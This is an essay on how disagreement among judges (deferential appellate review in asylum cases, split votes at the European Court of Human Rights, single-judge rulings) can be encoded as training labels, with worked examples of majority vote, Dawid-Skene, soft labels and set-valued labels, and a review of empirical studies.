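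Appeals courts had disagreed about how to review such rulings. Six circuits decided for themselves whether the facts amounted to persecution, and five deferred to the Board, according to Valdez's *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens’ Access to Judicial Review* (2026). The Supreme Court unanimously chose deference. Even when nobody disputes the facts, the Board's conclusion stands "unless any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to conclude to the contrary".

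Justice Jackson's opinion relies mainly on history. In 1992 the Court had applied a deferential test to the whole question of persecution, including how the legal standard applied to the facts. Four years later, Congress added language very similar to that test to the statute and restricted court review of immigration decisions in other ways. Jackson added that decisions about refugee status consist mostly of fact-finding, and that a judge must decide whether an applicant's story is credible before accepting it. *Loper Bright* did not change the result, because it doesn't apply where a statute itself requires deference.

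A single asylum claim can therefore involve several standards of review. The government agreed that courts should decide the legal test for persecution afresh. Courts apply the substantial-evidence standard to the facts and to whether those facts meet the test. If the applicant qualifies, the final decision to grant or refuse asylum stands unless it is "manifestly contrary to the law and an abuse of discretion". A dataset with a separate finding for each criterion, like *ImmigrationReason*, could also store each finding's standard of review.

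If Judge B denied the printer's claim and the Board agreed, the printer could win in the court of appeals only by showing that every reasonable judge would have granted it. Showing that a sensible judge like Judge A would have granted it would not be enough.

The ruling also affects how to read older labels. Before March 2026, "affirmed" could mean that appeals judges in New York agreed with a denial, but that those in Boston only found it tolerable. A dataset builder would need to check the standard used in each opinion rather than infer it from the circuit, because the Supreme Court noted that the six courts with the stricter approach sometimes deferred on the whole question anyway.

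### What "affirmed" means as a label

Suppose two lawyers, in separate cases, miss the deadline for an appeal because their assistants misread the rules. A federal trial judge can extend the deadline for "excusable neglect", another open-ended standard. Judge J grants an extension and Judge K refuses one on very similar facts. The losing side appeals in each case, and the higher court affirms both rulings because neither judge abused their discretion.

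In *Pincay v. Andrews* (2004), the federal appeals court for the western states upheld an extension for a party that had missed a deadline by mistake, and said it would have been hard pressed to reverse if the trial judge had refused.

If "affirmed" meant "correct", the training data would contain two contradictory correct answers. Deleting one as noise would remove a ruling that the higher court had approved. The better label for these facts is the set {extend, refuse}, so that training does not penalise a model for giving either answer.

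Both cases are needed to establish that set. Judge J's ruling alone shows that "extend" is acceptable, but not whether "refuse" is. A reversal is more informative, because if the higher court had held that no reasonable judge could refuse an extension on these facts, "extend" would be the only acceptable answer.

Affirmance under a deferential standard adds little evidence that the appeals court agrees with the trial judge. Suppose an appeals court would have reached the same result as the trial judge in 80 out of 100 cases. On de novo review, it would affirm those 80 and reverse the other 20. Under the abuse-of-discretion standard, it reverses only the five decisions it considers unreasonable and affirms 95, including 15 it would have decided differently. Knowing that the court affirmed therefore raises the chance that it shares the trial judge's view from 80 percent to only 84 percent (80/95).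 A trainer who gave affirmed decisions extra weight as "verified" would gain little.

The standards could be coded as follows for a yes-or-no question:

| Standard of review | Label if affirmed | Label if reversed on the merits |
|---|---|---|
| De novo | The first decision, as the single answer | The opposite answer |
| Clear error | The first finding, as a single answer that may be wrong | The opposite finding |
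| Substantial evidence, on facts | The same as for clear error | The opposite finding |
| Substantial evidence, on whether the facts meet a standard | The first decision is acceptable; the opposite is unknown | The opposite answer |
| Abuse of discretion | The first decision is acceptable; the opposite is unknown | The opposite answer |
| Habeas | The first decision is not plainly wrong; the opposite is unknown | The opposite answer |

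Findings of fact need a single answer because the town in *Bessemer City* either rejected the applicant for being a woman or did not. Two judges could reach opposite findings on the same evidence, and both findings could survive appeal, but at least one would be wrong. A set containing both answers would treat uncertainty about what happened as if the law permitted either answer.

The last column applies only when the higher court rejects the result itself. Courts often reverse because the first judge used the wrong test or gave inadequate reasons, and the judge may then reach the same result. Luz Cardoza-Fonseca's victory in the Supreme Court, for example, did not mean that she qualified for asylum.

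An affirmance can also leave mistakes uncorrected. Appeals judges may uphold a result despite an error that made no difference, and they usually consider only the points the parties raise. Urias-Orellana did not challenge the requirement that death threats cause significant suffering, so the Supreme Court didn't decide whether it was correct. A model should not learn the requirement as a rule the Court approved.

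Asylum data have another gap because only the applicant, not the government, can take a case from the Board to a court of appeals. Court records therefore contain many denials that judges found acceptable but no such grants. A trainer who built sets of answers from these records alone might conclude that the law nearly always permits denial and rarely permits asylum.

### Deference without several right answers

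Judges sometimes defer because they think more than one answer is acceptable. In *G v G* (1985), a custody dispute between parents, Lord Fraser wrote in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, that in most such cases "there is no right answer", and that an appeals court should not intervene just because it prefers a different solution. A trainer could cite this reasoning to support the underdetermination reading.

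Judges more often give other reasons for deferring. A trial judge has watched the witnesses and may notice hesitation that a transcript leaves out. In *Bessemer City*, the Supreme Court added that trial judges are experienced at finding facts and that repeating their work on appeal would take a lot of court resources for little gain in accuracy. These reasons can hold even if there is only one right answer.

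Deference can also depend on who has authority to decide. In *Richter*, the Supreme Court explained that the habeas statute keeps state courts as the main place for constitutional challenges to state convictions. The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026) treats the asylum ruling in *Urias-Orellana* as the forerunner of three decisions that June giving the executive branch great freedom over immigration enforcement. On that interpretation, the ruling is about how power is divided between courts and the government, whether or not "persecution" has a precise meaning.

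Dworkin separated these ideas with an example from the army. A sergeant ordered to take any five men on patrol can't choose wrongly. A sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced men has to use judgment and may make a mistake, even if no officer will review the choice. People say the sergeant has discretion in both situations, but only the first order permits several answers.

One way to distinguish these situations is to imagine that the appeal judges had the same evidence, time and authority as the first judge. If they would then decide the question themselves, their deference is not evidence that several answers are right. Lord Fraser's reason for deference, however, would still apply, because there would still be no single right answer for them to find.

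The asylum system comes close to providing this test. Under its regulations, the Board accepts an immigration judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly erroneous, but it can decide afresh whether those facts add up to a well-founded fear. The Board would therefore decide the printer's claim for itself, while the court of appeals would ask only whether the Board's answer was reasonable. Her facts and the asylum standard are the same at both stages, so the wider range of acceptable answers on appeal comes from the court's deference to the Board. A trainer who labelled her case {grant, deny} on that basis alone would mistake a limit on the court's power for a feature of the asylum standard.

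## How learning methods handle conflicting labels

After deciding what a split between judges means, a trainer must turn it into a training target. Suppose a seven-judge Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights votes 5–2 that a country violated the right to a fair trial. Given the facts of the case, the model outputs a probability *q* that there was a violation, and training moves *q* towards the target. If the dissenters made a mistake, the target is about 0.985. If the model should learn the split itself, the target is 5/7, or about 0.714. If the law permits either answer, no single value of *q* is right.

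### Weighing the votes

Majority vote is the simplest method. It sets the target at 1 and forgets the two dissents.

A calculation with Bayes' rule keeps some of the doubt. Assume that the case has one right answer, that both answers start out equally likely, and that each judge independently gets it wrong 20 percent of the time. If there was a violation, five judges were right and two were wrong, which has a probability proportional to 0.8⁵ × 0.2². If there was no violation, the figure is 0.2⁵ × 0.8². Dividing one by the other gives the odds of a violation:

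(0.8/0.2)⁵⁻² = 4³ = 64 to 1

Odds of 64 to 1 are a probability of 64/65, or about 0.985. Only the margin matters here, so a 3–0 committee decision and a 10–7 Grand Chamber decision would also give these odds. A reader who finds 0.985 too high for a 10–7 vote has reason to doubt the assumptions, since the arithmetic is correct.

One assumption is that all the judges are equally reliable. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the right answers and each person's reliability together, originally to work out patients' true responses from conflicting records. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it a workhorse of the field. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, explain the mathematics. Each judge *m* has a confusion matrix *A*ₘ, whose entry *A*ₘ(*j*, *k*) is the chance that the judge votes *j* when the right answer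 is *k*. The algorithm alternates between two estimates:

1. It starts with a guess about each case, such as the share of votes. The 5–2 case counts as 0.71 of a violation and 0.29 of a non-violation.
2. It compares each judge's votes with these guesses over all the cases and works out how often that judge makes each kind of mistake.
3. It recalculates the probability of each answer *k* in each case, in proportion to *d*(*k*) × *A*₁(*v*₁, *k*) × … × *A*₇(*v*₇, *k*). Here *d*(*k*) is how common answer *k* is overall, and *v*₁ to *v*₇ are the seven votes.
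4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Dawid and Skene's method can work well when right answers exist. On Bluebird, a set of 108 items labelled by 39 online workers, its error rate was 12.0 percent, compared with 21.3 percent for majority vote.

But the algorithm has no known correct answers to check its estimates against. As with Fischman's decision rates, reversing every estimated answer and adjusting the judges' matrices to match would fit the votes equally well. Ibrahim and colleagues note that users can rule out the reversed solution by assuming that each annotator is usually right.

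Other versions of the model let cases differ in difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes one called GLAD, in which the chance that judge *m* is right about case *i* is 1/(1 + e^(−αₘβᵢ)), where αₘ is the judge's ability and βᵢ is how easy the case is. As βᵢ approaches zero, every judge's chance of being right approaches one half and the votes provide almost no information, but GLAD still assumes that the case has a right answer.

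The table shows how much the result for the 5–2 vote depends on assumptions about the judges. Each later row changes one of the first row's assumptions.

| Assumption | Odds of a violation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Seven independent judges, each right 80% of the time | 64 to 1 | 0.985 |
| Only one complaint in ten is justified | 7.1 to 1 | 0.88 |
| The case is harder, and each judge is right two-thirds of the time | 8 to 1 | 0.89 |
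| Each judge finds a violation in 90% of justified complaints and 40% of unjustified ones | 1.6 to 1 | 0.62 |
| The five in the majority are right 60% of the time and the two dissenters 95% | 1 to 48 | 0.02 |
| Two of the five copied a colleague's view | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Three of the five copied a colleague's view | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |

### Errors that judges share

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that, once the right answer is fixed, one person's mistake doesn't make another person's more likely. This may be nearly true of online workers who never meet. But judges on a panel discuss the case, read the same summary of the facts and, on many courts, prefer not to dissent. If three of the five judges in the majority simply adopted a colleague's opinion, the vote contains only two independent opinions on each side and gives the trainer no evidence for either, as the last row shows.

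Dissents at the European court cluster in certain cases, unlike independent errors. Xu and colleagues found that only about 7 percent of the decisions in their split-vote dataset were divided. If judges erred independently 20 percent of the time, about 79 percent of seven-judge votes would be divided. An error rate of about 1 percent would match the observed share, but then about 97 percent of divided votes would have a single dissenter. In Chambers, only about 60 percent do. The clustering could occur because those cases are harder or because some judges tend to vote together.

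Ibrahim and colleagues describe an extension for annotators who tend to make the same mistakes. It groups them by how closely their answers match, estimates one collective opinion for each group, and then combines those opinions. In a simulated test, this was more accurate than ignoring the groups. On a court, the groups might be the appointees of different parties. If the five judges in the majority were in one group and the two dissenters in another, the algorithm would treat the vote as closer to 1–1 than 5–2. It could break the tie only by estimating which group was more reliable, and nobody can determine that from the votes without assuming what the law requires.

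### Building the judges' mistakes into the model

A trainer can also leave the recorded votes alone and add the expected mistakes to the model. The extra component is a table of error rates, usually called a noise-transition matrix. With a 20 percent error rate, a model that gives a violation the probability *f* should expect each judge to vote for one with probability

0.8*f* + 0.2(1 − *f*)

Training adjusts the model's prediction for the judges' expected mistakes before comparing it with their votes, so the model can be certain of a violation without being penalised for those mistakes. One version, called a crowd layer, puts a separate matrix for each annotator on top of a shared network, and the matrices are discarded after training.

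For the 5–2 vote alone, the best value of *f* is 6/7, or 0.857, because 0.8 × 6/7 + 0.2 × 1/7 = 5/7. This is lower than 0.985 because the method scores each vote separately and ignores that all seven concern one case with one answer. The 0.857 is best understood as a rate. If six in seven cases with this description involved a violation, judges with a 20 percent error rate would vote to find a violation five times in seven. A rate makes more sense for thin records, such as those of the immigration courts, in which two cases can look identical and still deserve different results.

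The basic matrix also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same in every case. A judge who is strict about religious claims and lenient about political ones would get a single matrix that described neither habit. Newer methods let the matrix vary with the facts, but then the same rulings can fit more than one explanation. If judges grant 70 percent of a certain type of claim, it could be that all of the claims deserve to succeed and the judges get 30 percent wrong, or that only 70 percent deserve to succeed and the judges make no mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues call separating these explanations "fundamentally challenging". One method they review separates them by assuming that a person's error rates change only in occasional, unusual cases. Ideological voting doesn't fit that assumption, since it can affect every case on a subject.

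### Learning the split itself

Under the distribution reading, the trainer uses the vote shares as the target. The usual loss, or penalty, is cross-entropy:

*L*(*q*) = −(5/7) log *q* − (2/7) log(1 − *q*)

Setting the slope to zero gives (5/7)/*q* = (2/7)/(1 − *q*), so the loss is lowest at *q* = 5/7. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.60 there, 0.69 at *q* = 0.5 and 1.20 at *q* = 0.985. A model that predicts 0.5 therefore has a much lower loss than one that predicts 0.985, as the error reading recommends.

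The seven weighted copies that Steging and Zbiegień tried add up to exactly the same loss as the soft label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that the expected loss is also the same if training picks one vote at random each time it returns to a case. In their image-labelling experiments, random draws did slightly better than soft labels when each image had only a few votes, and equally well when it had about fifty.

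More elaborate training methods may not justify their added complexity. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues tested 14 methods on six datasets in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (2026). In the 2025 version of the study, training on soft labels, or on a separate copy of each example for each annotator's label, often performed best.

Seven votes are a small sample of a large court. Even if the seven judges had voted independently, a 5–2 split could plausibly have come from a court where anywhere from about 30 to 95 percent of judges would find a violation. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) measured how sample size affects what models learn, using 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had said whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli trained models on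 smaller samples of these answers. With answers from about ten people per pair, a model came close to the overall proportions of answers, but it needed 20 to 50 people per pair to learn which pairs people disagreed about. Kohli expects the exact numbers to differ for other tasks.

A simpler technique, label smoothing, slightly lowers the certainty of every label, for example by changing every 1 to 0.95. Kohli found that it could not replace real votes. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's disagreement was 0.64 with soft labels and at most 0.49 with any amount of smoothing. Smoothing would give the 5–2 case and a 7–0 case the same label, so a model could not learn from the labels that the 5–2 case was more contested.

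### A separate output for each judge

A model can also predict how each judge would vote. For the Chamber, it would have seven outputs, and the trainer could average them to get a soft label. Language models can do something similar without special training. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave language models examples of how each annotator had labelled other items. The models predicted the annotators' new labels effectively, and combining the predictions gave competitive soft labels.

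Modelling each judge separately and averaging the outputs suits courts where disagreement follows ideology, because the trainer can update the average when the bench changes. If two judges who nearly always find a violation retire, the trainer removes their outputs and the soft label falls without retraining. New judges are harder to model because they have no record to learn from. Xu and colleagues add that judges at the European court serve limited terms, sit in changing combinations, and don't behave consistently over time.

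The crowd layer also has a separate component for each person, but it treats the differences between judges as distortions to remove. Here the model is supposed to learn those differences.

### One judge, one label

Most asylum decisions come from a single judge, so there are no votes to average. Dawid and Skene's method fails here because it estimates each annotator's reliability from items that several annotators have labeled. The mathematical guarantees that Ibrahim and colleagues describe generally require three annotators to label many of the same items, or two under stricter conditions.

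Similar cases can still provide soft labels. Suppose seven applicants with almost identical files go to seven randomly chosen judges, and five applicants win. The seven labels push the model towards predicting a 5/7 chance of winning, just as a 5–2 vote would. This works only if the files contain the facts that decided the cases and the trainer leaves the judge's name out of the model's inputs, since the model would otherwise learn the habits of individual judges.

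Random assignment is also essential. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) examines non-random assignment among doctors and other experts. If one specialist sees nearly all the patients of a certain type and always treats them the same way, a model will predict that treatment with high confidence, which can be mistaken for agreement within the profession. The paper proposes estimating which past decisions most influenced a prediction and checking whether they came from several experts or only one. Trainers could use the same check for an immigration judge with a specialised docket.

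The model may also memorise each case's only label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained models on randomly drawn labels and redrew them less and less often. The error in the predicted proportions rose from 0.50 when they redrew the labels on every pass through the data to 0.67 when they redrew them every 50 passes. A single judge's decision is like a label that is never redrawn, so the model must see many similar cases, or stop training early, to learn how decisions vary.

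A single annotator could also report how sure they are. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) found that such reports made better training labels than plain answers when only one person had labelled each image. Judges don't attach percentages to their rulings, but a judge who calls a case close in an opinion gives a rough hint of their uncertainty.

### Cases with more than one acceptable answer

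On the underdetermination reading, the label is the set of answers that the law allows. A suitable loss adds up the probability that the model gives to everything in the set:

*L* = −log(sum of *q* over the acceptable answers)

Suppose the law allows a sentence of three, four or five years. A model that puts 80 percent of its probability on those sentences and 20 percent on ten years has a loss of −log 0.8, or 0.22. Moving the 20 percent to the allowed sentences would reduce the loss to zero, however the probability was divided among them.

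In the 5–2 case, the set is {violation, no violation}. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the loss is always zero and the model learns nothing from the case. Researchers use the same formula in partial-label learning, where only one label in the set is correct. The loss is therefore the same for an open case as for a case whose answer the annotator didn't know.

To teach a model that the law leaves a case open, the trainer needs a third output. The options become "the law requires a finding of violation", "the law requires a finding of no violation" and "the law permits either", and the 5–2 case gets the third label. If the trainer merges open cases into one of the other categories, the data no longer shows which cases were open. *Position: Every Ground Truth Is a Human Construction* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) gives the example of a widely used dataset that sorts mushrooms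 into edible and poisonous, based on a field guide. The dataset's creator put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, and nobody can now tell from the data which ones they were.

The vote count does not show which cases deserve the third label. All seven judges might believe that only their own answer is correct, or all seven might think that either answer is acceptable and vote for the one they slightly prefer. Xu, Santosh and Plank make a similar distinction for people who compare AI answers. An annotator who reports a tie is indifferent, while two annotators who choose different answers disagree. Judges can't vote for a tie, so a trainer would have to get the label from the dissenting opinions, from lawyers who assess each case, or from pairs of opposite decisions that a higher court has upheld.

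A model that can abstain declines to answer when it is too unsure. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining, the model should answer only when its probability for one side is above 0.8. In the 5–2 case, a model trained on the error reading's target of 0.985 would answer, while one trained on 0.714 would decline. Declining would not mean that the law is open, since the model might also decline in a case that any lawyer could answer, just because the training data contained nothing like it.

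### Deleting the difficult examples

Another common way to deal with noise is to delete examples that annotators disagree on or that the model keeps getting wrong during training. This can remove careless mistakes, but it can also remove difficult examples with correct labels, since these also lead to disagreement and repeated errors.

Difficult cases often show where the boundary of an open-ended standard lies. Suppose judges grant every asylum claim when the risk of persecution is above 30 percent, deny every claim when it is below 2 percent, and disagree in between. If the trainer deletes the cases on which judges disagree, a model could draw the line anywhere between 2 and 30 percent and still fit the remaining data. The deleted range includes the Supreme Court's example of a one-in-ten risk, which helps define "well-founded fear" more than obvious claims do.

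Research on other kinds of text supports this concern. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) cites one study in which training only on high-agreement examples could make a model worse, and another in which training on ambiguous examples helped a model handle unfamiliar data.

### From noise to human label variation

For decades most researchers treated disagreement between annotators as noise. Dawid and Skene's method is an example, since it uses disagreement only to recover a hidden right answer. Plank named the alternative *human label variation*, meaning plausible differences between annotators, which may arise because an item is ambiguous, because people see it differently or because several answers are correct. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it suggests that the different views cannot all hold. Plank still counts lapses of attention as errors, and describes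 telling errors from variation as an important challenge.

Researchers have changed how they score models as well as how they train them. Plank complained in 2022 that most papers with new methods for learning from label variation still tested them against a single correct label. A series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements began in 2021, and *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) reports that the third edition dropped single-answer scoring entirely. Models had to predict either the proportion of annotators who gave each answer or each annotator's choice.

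Xu, Santosh and Plank went further in October 2025, arguing that researchers first saw variation in labels as noise, then as a signal that improves models, and should now treat it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it reflects the diversity of human values. Their proposals concern the preference data used to train chatbots. Chatbot users may reasonably want different things, so respecting their variety has some value of its own. That is harder to argue for the judges in the printer's case, whose differences determine whether she is deported.

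The practical case for keeping disagreement in the labels is strongest when a model is meant to predict where people differ. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared soft labels with majority labels on three datasets of sentences, polite requests and images. Soft labels brought the models' probabilities 32 percent closer to the annotators' on average. Accuracy rose from 51.8 to 55.3 percent on one dataset and did not change significantly on the others. In *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness*, Kurniawan and colleagues (2026) also found that training on variation made models fairer under some conditions. Keeping the individual votes also lets a trainer use either soft or majority labels, which isn't possible if only the majority is recorded.

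Keeping disagreement in the labels doesn't always improve a model's answers. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), models trained on single labels were the best at naming the emotions in a text, while those trained on soft labels, which record the proportion of people who chose each emotion, gave better probabilities. Someone who needs a ruling might prefer the first kind, and someone deciding whether to settle a lawsuit might prefer the second. Some of the reported gains from soft labels are unsurprising, since a model trained to match those proportions should do better on a test of how well it matches them.

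### Votes and what the law requires

Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target rather than an estimate of it. This argument depends on which disagreements count as legitimate. One of their examples is a blurry photograph that people might reasonably label as a cat or a dog. The distribution correctly describes what people see in the photograph but not which animal it shows, since the animal was either a cat or a dog.

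Legal theorists could make the same objection to soft labels for court decisions. If two of the five judges in the majority had been ill and their replacements had voted the other way, the label would have been 3/7, even though the facts and the European Convention were the same. Högberg and colleagues warn that reusing an existing "ground truth" without question may only reproduce current practice. A model trained on votes would reproduce the current judges' views, including any mistake that most of them share.

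The objection applies to other labels too. A majority label also comes from counting votes, and would also have changed if the two judges had fallen ill. The 0.985 depends on a 20 percent error rate that someone had to assume, even though it looks more like a statement about the law. A trainer who wants labels that reflect what the law requires needs legal arguments to support them, whichever algorithm uses them.

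The objection also has less force when the model is meant for prediction. A lawyer advising the applicant before the hearing wants to know how judges are likely to vote, and 0.714 is a sensible answer if the seven votes are representative. It would not be a suitable answer in a judgment, because a court finds either a violation or no violation.

Xu, Santosh and Plank suggest learning from how courts handle disagreement. A court has to issue one binding ruling, but it can publish the dissents alongside it. An AI system could likewise give a single answer and set out the competing arguments. A model trained this way on the 5–2 case would find a violation and then explain why two judges disagreed. Its training data would need to include the text of the dissents.

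## Experiments that trained or tested models on divergent legal judgments

The European Court of Human Rights publishes its judges' votes, so researchers can train a model on real vote shares and check its predictions against other votes. Xu and colleagues were the first to do this systematically for a court, in their study of split votes.

### Predicting a divided court

The judgments state each vote in a fairly fixed form, such as "by nine votes to eight", and Xu and colleagues wrote a program to extract the numbers. Their dataset covers about 11,000 cases. Applicants often allege violations of several articles of the European Convention, and the judges vote on each article separately, so the dataset contains 17,604 case-article pairs. About 7 percent of these pairs have a split vote.

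Xu and colleagues trained LegalBERT, a small language model pretrained on legal text, on cases from 2001 to 2016. Given the facts and the list of disputed articles, the model predicted which articles the Court had found violated. They tested it on the newest 1,000 cases, from 2017 to 2019, and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted violations that were correct with the share of actual violations that the model predicted. It scored 69.3 out of 100 on unanimous pairs and 53.7 on split ones.

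They also trained a second model without the facts, so it could only learn how common each outcome was. On unanimous pairs, including the facts typically multiplied the probability assigned to the recorded outcome by about 1.7. On split pairs, it slightly lowered that probability. Among split pairs, the model given the facts did not do noticeably worse on close votes than on lone dissents.

The model would score low on split pairs whether the majority made a mistake, the summary omitted the deciding facts, or the law allowed either outcome.

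Xu and colleagues then trained the model on soft labels. The distance in this table is the average gap, in percentage points, between the probability the model gave to a violation and the share of judges who voted for one.

| Test result | Trained on outcomes | Trained on vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| F1, all pairs | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| F1, split pairs | 53.7 | 46.2 |
| Distance from the votes, all pairs | 26.2 | 25.8 |
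| Distance from the votes, split pairs | 41.0 | 40.7 |

Soft labels barely brought the model closer to the judges, and its F1 score fell. This is a weak test of the distribution reading because the soft labels were almost the same as the majority-vote labels. A unanimous vote gives a label of 1 or 0 either way, and a 6–1 vote only changes the label from 1 to 0.86. If the minority in the 7% of votes that were split averages a fifth of the judges, soft labels change the target by only 0.07 × 0.2 = 0.014 on average.

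The test set also had only 112 split pairs, and scores on them varied by several points between training runs. On 135 split pairs from slightly earlier cases, used to tune the models, soft labels raised F1 from 42.2 to 44.5 and cut the distance from 40.9 to 35.4. Xu and colleagues suggest that some questions that divided the judges in the training years had been settled by the time of the test cases.

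A model can also get closer to split votes without learning anything about them. A constant prediction of 50 percent would be 36 points from a 6–1 vote and 7 points from a 4–3 vote, both closer than the trained model's average of 41. When Xu and colleagues moved all the model's predictions towards 50 percent, the distance fell to 28.3 on split pairs but rose from 25.1 to 37.2 on unanimous pairs. A fair test therefore has to include both split and unanimous cases.

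To find out why judges disagreed, Xu and colleagues compared split votes in different types of case. Votes were slightly more divided when the accused country was a strong democracy, and less divided in cases the Court had marked as especially important. The largest difference was for applicants the Court considered vulnerable, a term it has never defined. Split votes in their cases were on average about as divided as a 5–2 vote. This would fit the underdetermination reading, since judges have to decide for themselves who counts as vulnerable. However, the result is less certain than the paper suggests, because the reported *p*-value is 0.006 but the test statistic of 1.89 corresponds to about 0.06.

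Xu and colleagues deferred testing large language models to a separate study. Later experiments with these models have addressed different questions, including whether a model can predict a judge's vote from the judge's legal philosophy.

### Predicting a particular judge

If disagreement comes from judges' stable habits, a model should predict better when it is given the judge's identity. Dunn, Sagun and colleagues predicted the outcomes of asylum cases with about 80 percent accuracy from the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality, but that figure doesn't isolate how much the judge's identity contributed.

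Research on the US Supreme Court has used the justices' identities for longer. In 2004, Ruger and colleagues combined decision trees for the whole Court with separate trees for each justice. According to Xu and colleagues, the trees' performance differed between liberal and conservative justices. *DRAssist* (2025) describes a later method, by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, that predicts one justice's vote from the other eight votes in the case and all nine justices' past votes, without considering what the case is about. It was right 83 percent of the time. Part of this accuracy is easy to achieve, because copying the other eight votes always works in a unanimous case. The method still relies on justices voting in stable groups, which is a reason not to treat their votes as independent evidence of the right answer.

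In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) measured how much a judge's identity helps predict rulings, using 18,937 French appeals court rulings on whether a child should live with the mother, live with the father or alternate between them. Zambrano trained some models each on a single judge's rulings and another on rulings pooled from many judges. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score of 92.85, compared with 82.63 for the pooled model, even though the pooled model had 20 to 100 times as many training examples. The single-judge models did not predict other judges' rulings well.

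The ten-point gap probably overstates the effect of the judge's identity, because it compares the best single-judge models with the pooled model. A judge who nearly always chooses the mother is also easy to predict, whatever the facts. The judges also worked in different places, and fathers won 16 percent of rulings in Paris and 30 percent in Agen, so a single-judge model may partly have learned the local mix of families.

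Even so, habits this stable are evidence against treating the disagreement as independent random mistakes. Underdetermined law fits the disagreement better than error does, because the French Civil Code lists factors that judges may consider, such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities, without saying how much weight each one should have. This conclusion is not based on the F1 scores.

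French law also limits this kind of research. In 2019 France banned people from reusing judges' names to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict the judges' professional conduct. Zambrano replaced the names with pseudonyms to comply with French privacy law. Researchers can train one model per judge using pseudonyms, but a lawyer with a new case would not know which model to use.

A model may be able to predict a judge's answer from a description of the judge's legal philosophy, without the judge's name. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, used US Supreme Court cases with one majority opinion and one dissent. They had language models score justices on fourteen questions based on their earlier opinions, such as whether the justice leaned towards natural law or legal positivism. They then gave a model the facts of a new case, the legal question and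 one justice's scores, without the name, and asked how that justice would answer.

Without the scores, accuracy was 50 percent by design. Each model received the same text for the author of the majority opinion and the author of the dissent, who gave opposite answers, so it could be right about only one of them. With the scores, average accuracy across ten models rose to 61.7 percent, and the best model reached 71.2 percent. Average accuracy rose from 9 to 41 percent for the dissenters and fell from 91 to 83 percent for the majority authors.

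These results suggest that some disagreement on the Court comes from the justices' consistent views about law rather than from carelessness. But they don't help decide whether the law leaves the answer open or some justices get it wrong. Dworkin would say that one legal philosophy is better than its rivals, and that a justice who consistently applies a worse one is still making errors.

### Statistical precedent

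*Statistical Precedent* (Copus, 2020) proposes that US federal appeals courts use their past decisions to find rulings that most of their judges would reject. These courts have too many cases for judges to read each other's decisions. A model trained on thousands of earlier appeals estimates what share of all possible three-judge panels would reverse a given lower-court decision.

Copus uses this estimate to define two measures. A decision's *degree of error* is the share of panels that would disagree with it. A case's *instability* is the share of panels that would disagree with the majority of panels, so it can't exceed 50 percent. For example, if 20 percent of panels would reverse a decision, the case's instability is 20 percent. Fischman's measure of inconsistency is the chance that two randomly chosen panels would disagree about a case, which here is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 percent.

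Copus trained a model on 16,357 observations from civil appeals in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, and tested it on 1,890 from 2011 and 2012. The model's estimates matched actual reversal rates well on average. Among published panel decisions with an estimated degree of error above 70 percent, 29 percent had a dissent, compared with about 17 percent of published decisions overall. Later courts were also more likely to treat decisions with a high estimated degree of error negatively. Cases with high instability were more likely to lead to a published opinion, and other courts cited those opinions more often.

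The model's inputs included the subject of the case, the district judge, who had won and what kind of lawyers each side had, but not the facts or the arguments. An estimate of 40 percent is therefore ambiguous. Panels might divide 40–60 over every case in the group, or they might all agree to reverse four cases in ten and uphold the rest. Copus acknowledges this in a footnote. The same problem kept Fischman from working out inconsistency from decision rates alone.

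Copus's degree of error is based on a version of the error reading, in which the court's collective view defines the right answer. He defends this partly with Condorcet's jury theorem: if each panel is more likely to be right than wrong, and the panels err independently, a majority of many panels is more likely to be right than any single one. Copus also argues that the judges' collective view has democratic legitimacy, because the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them, and that following it would at least make the law more predictable.

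The tests can't confirm that the flagged decisions were wrong, because dissents and later criticism also come from judges. If most of the court shared a mistake, the model would flag the decisions of the few panels that avoided it. Copus wants courts to send flagged decisions to other judges for a second look, not reverse them automatically. Someone training a model could similarly ask a lawyer to reread unusual decisions instead of deleting them.

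Copus treats cases near 50 percent differently, as a sign that the law is too undeveloped to produce agreement and that judges should clarify it. This is close to the underdetermination reading.

### One model, twenty answers

A single model can also give different answers to the same legal question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on federal appeals decided 2–1. Each question summarised the facts and the best arguments for both sides, with the names changed, and asked which side should win. They put every question to three models 20 times, with the models set to be as close to deterministic as possible.

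A model counted as unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it was given. All of these models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

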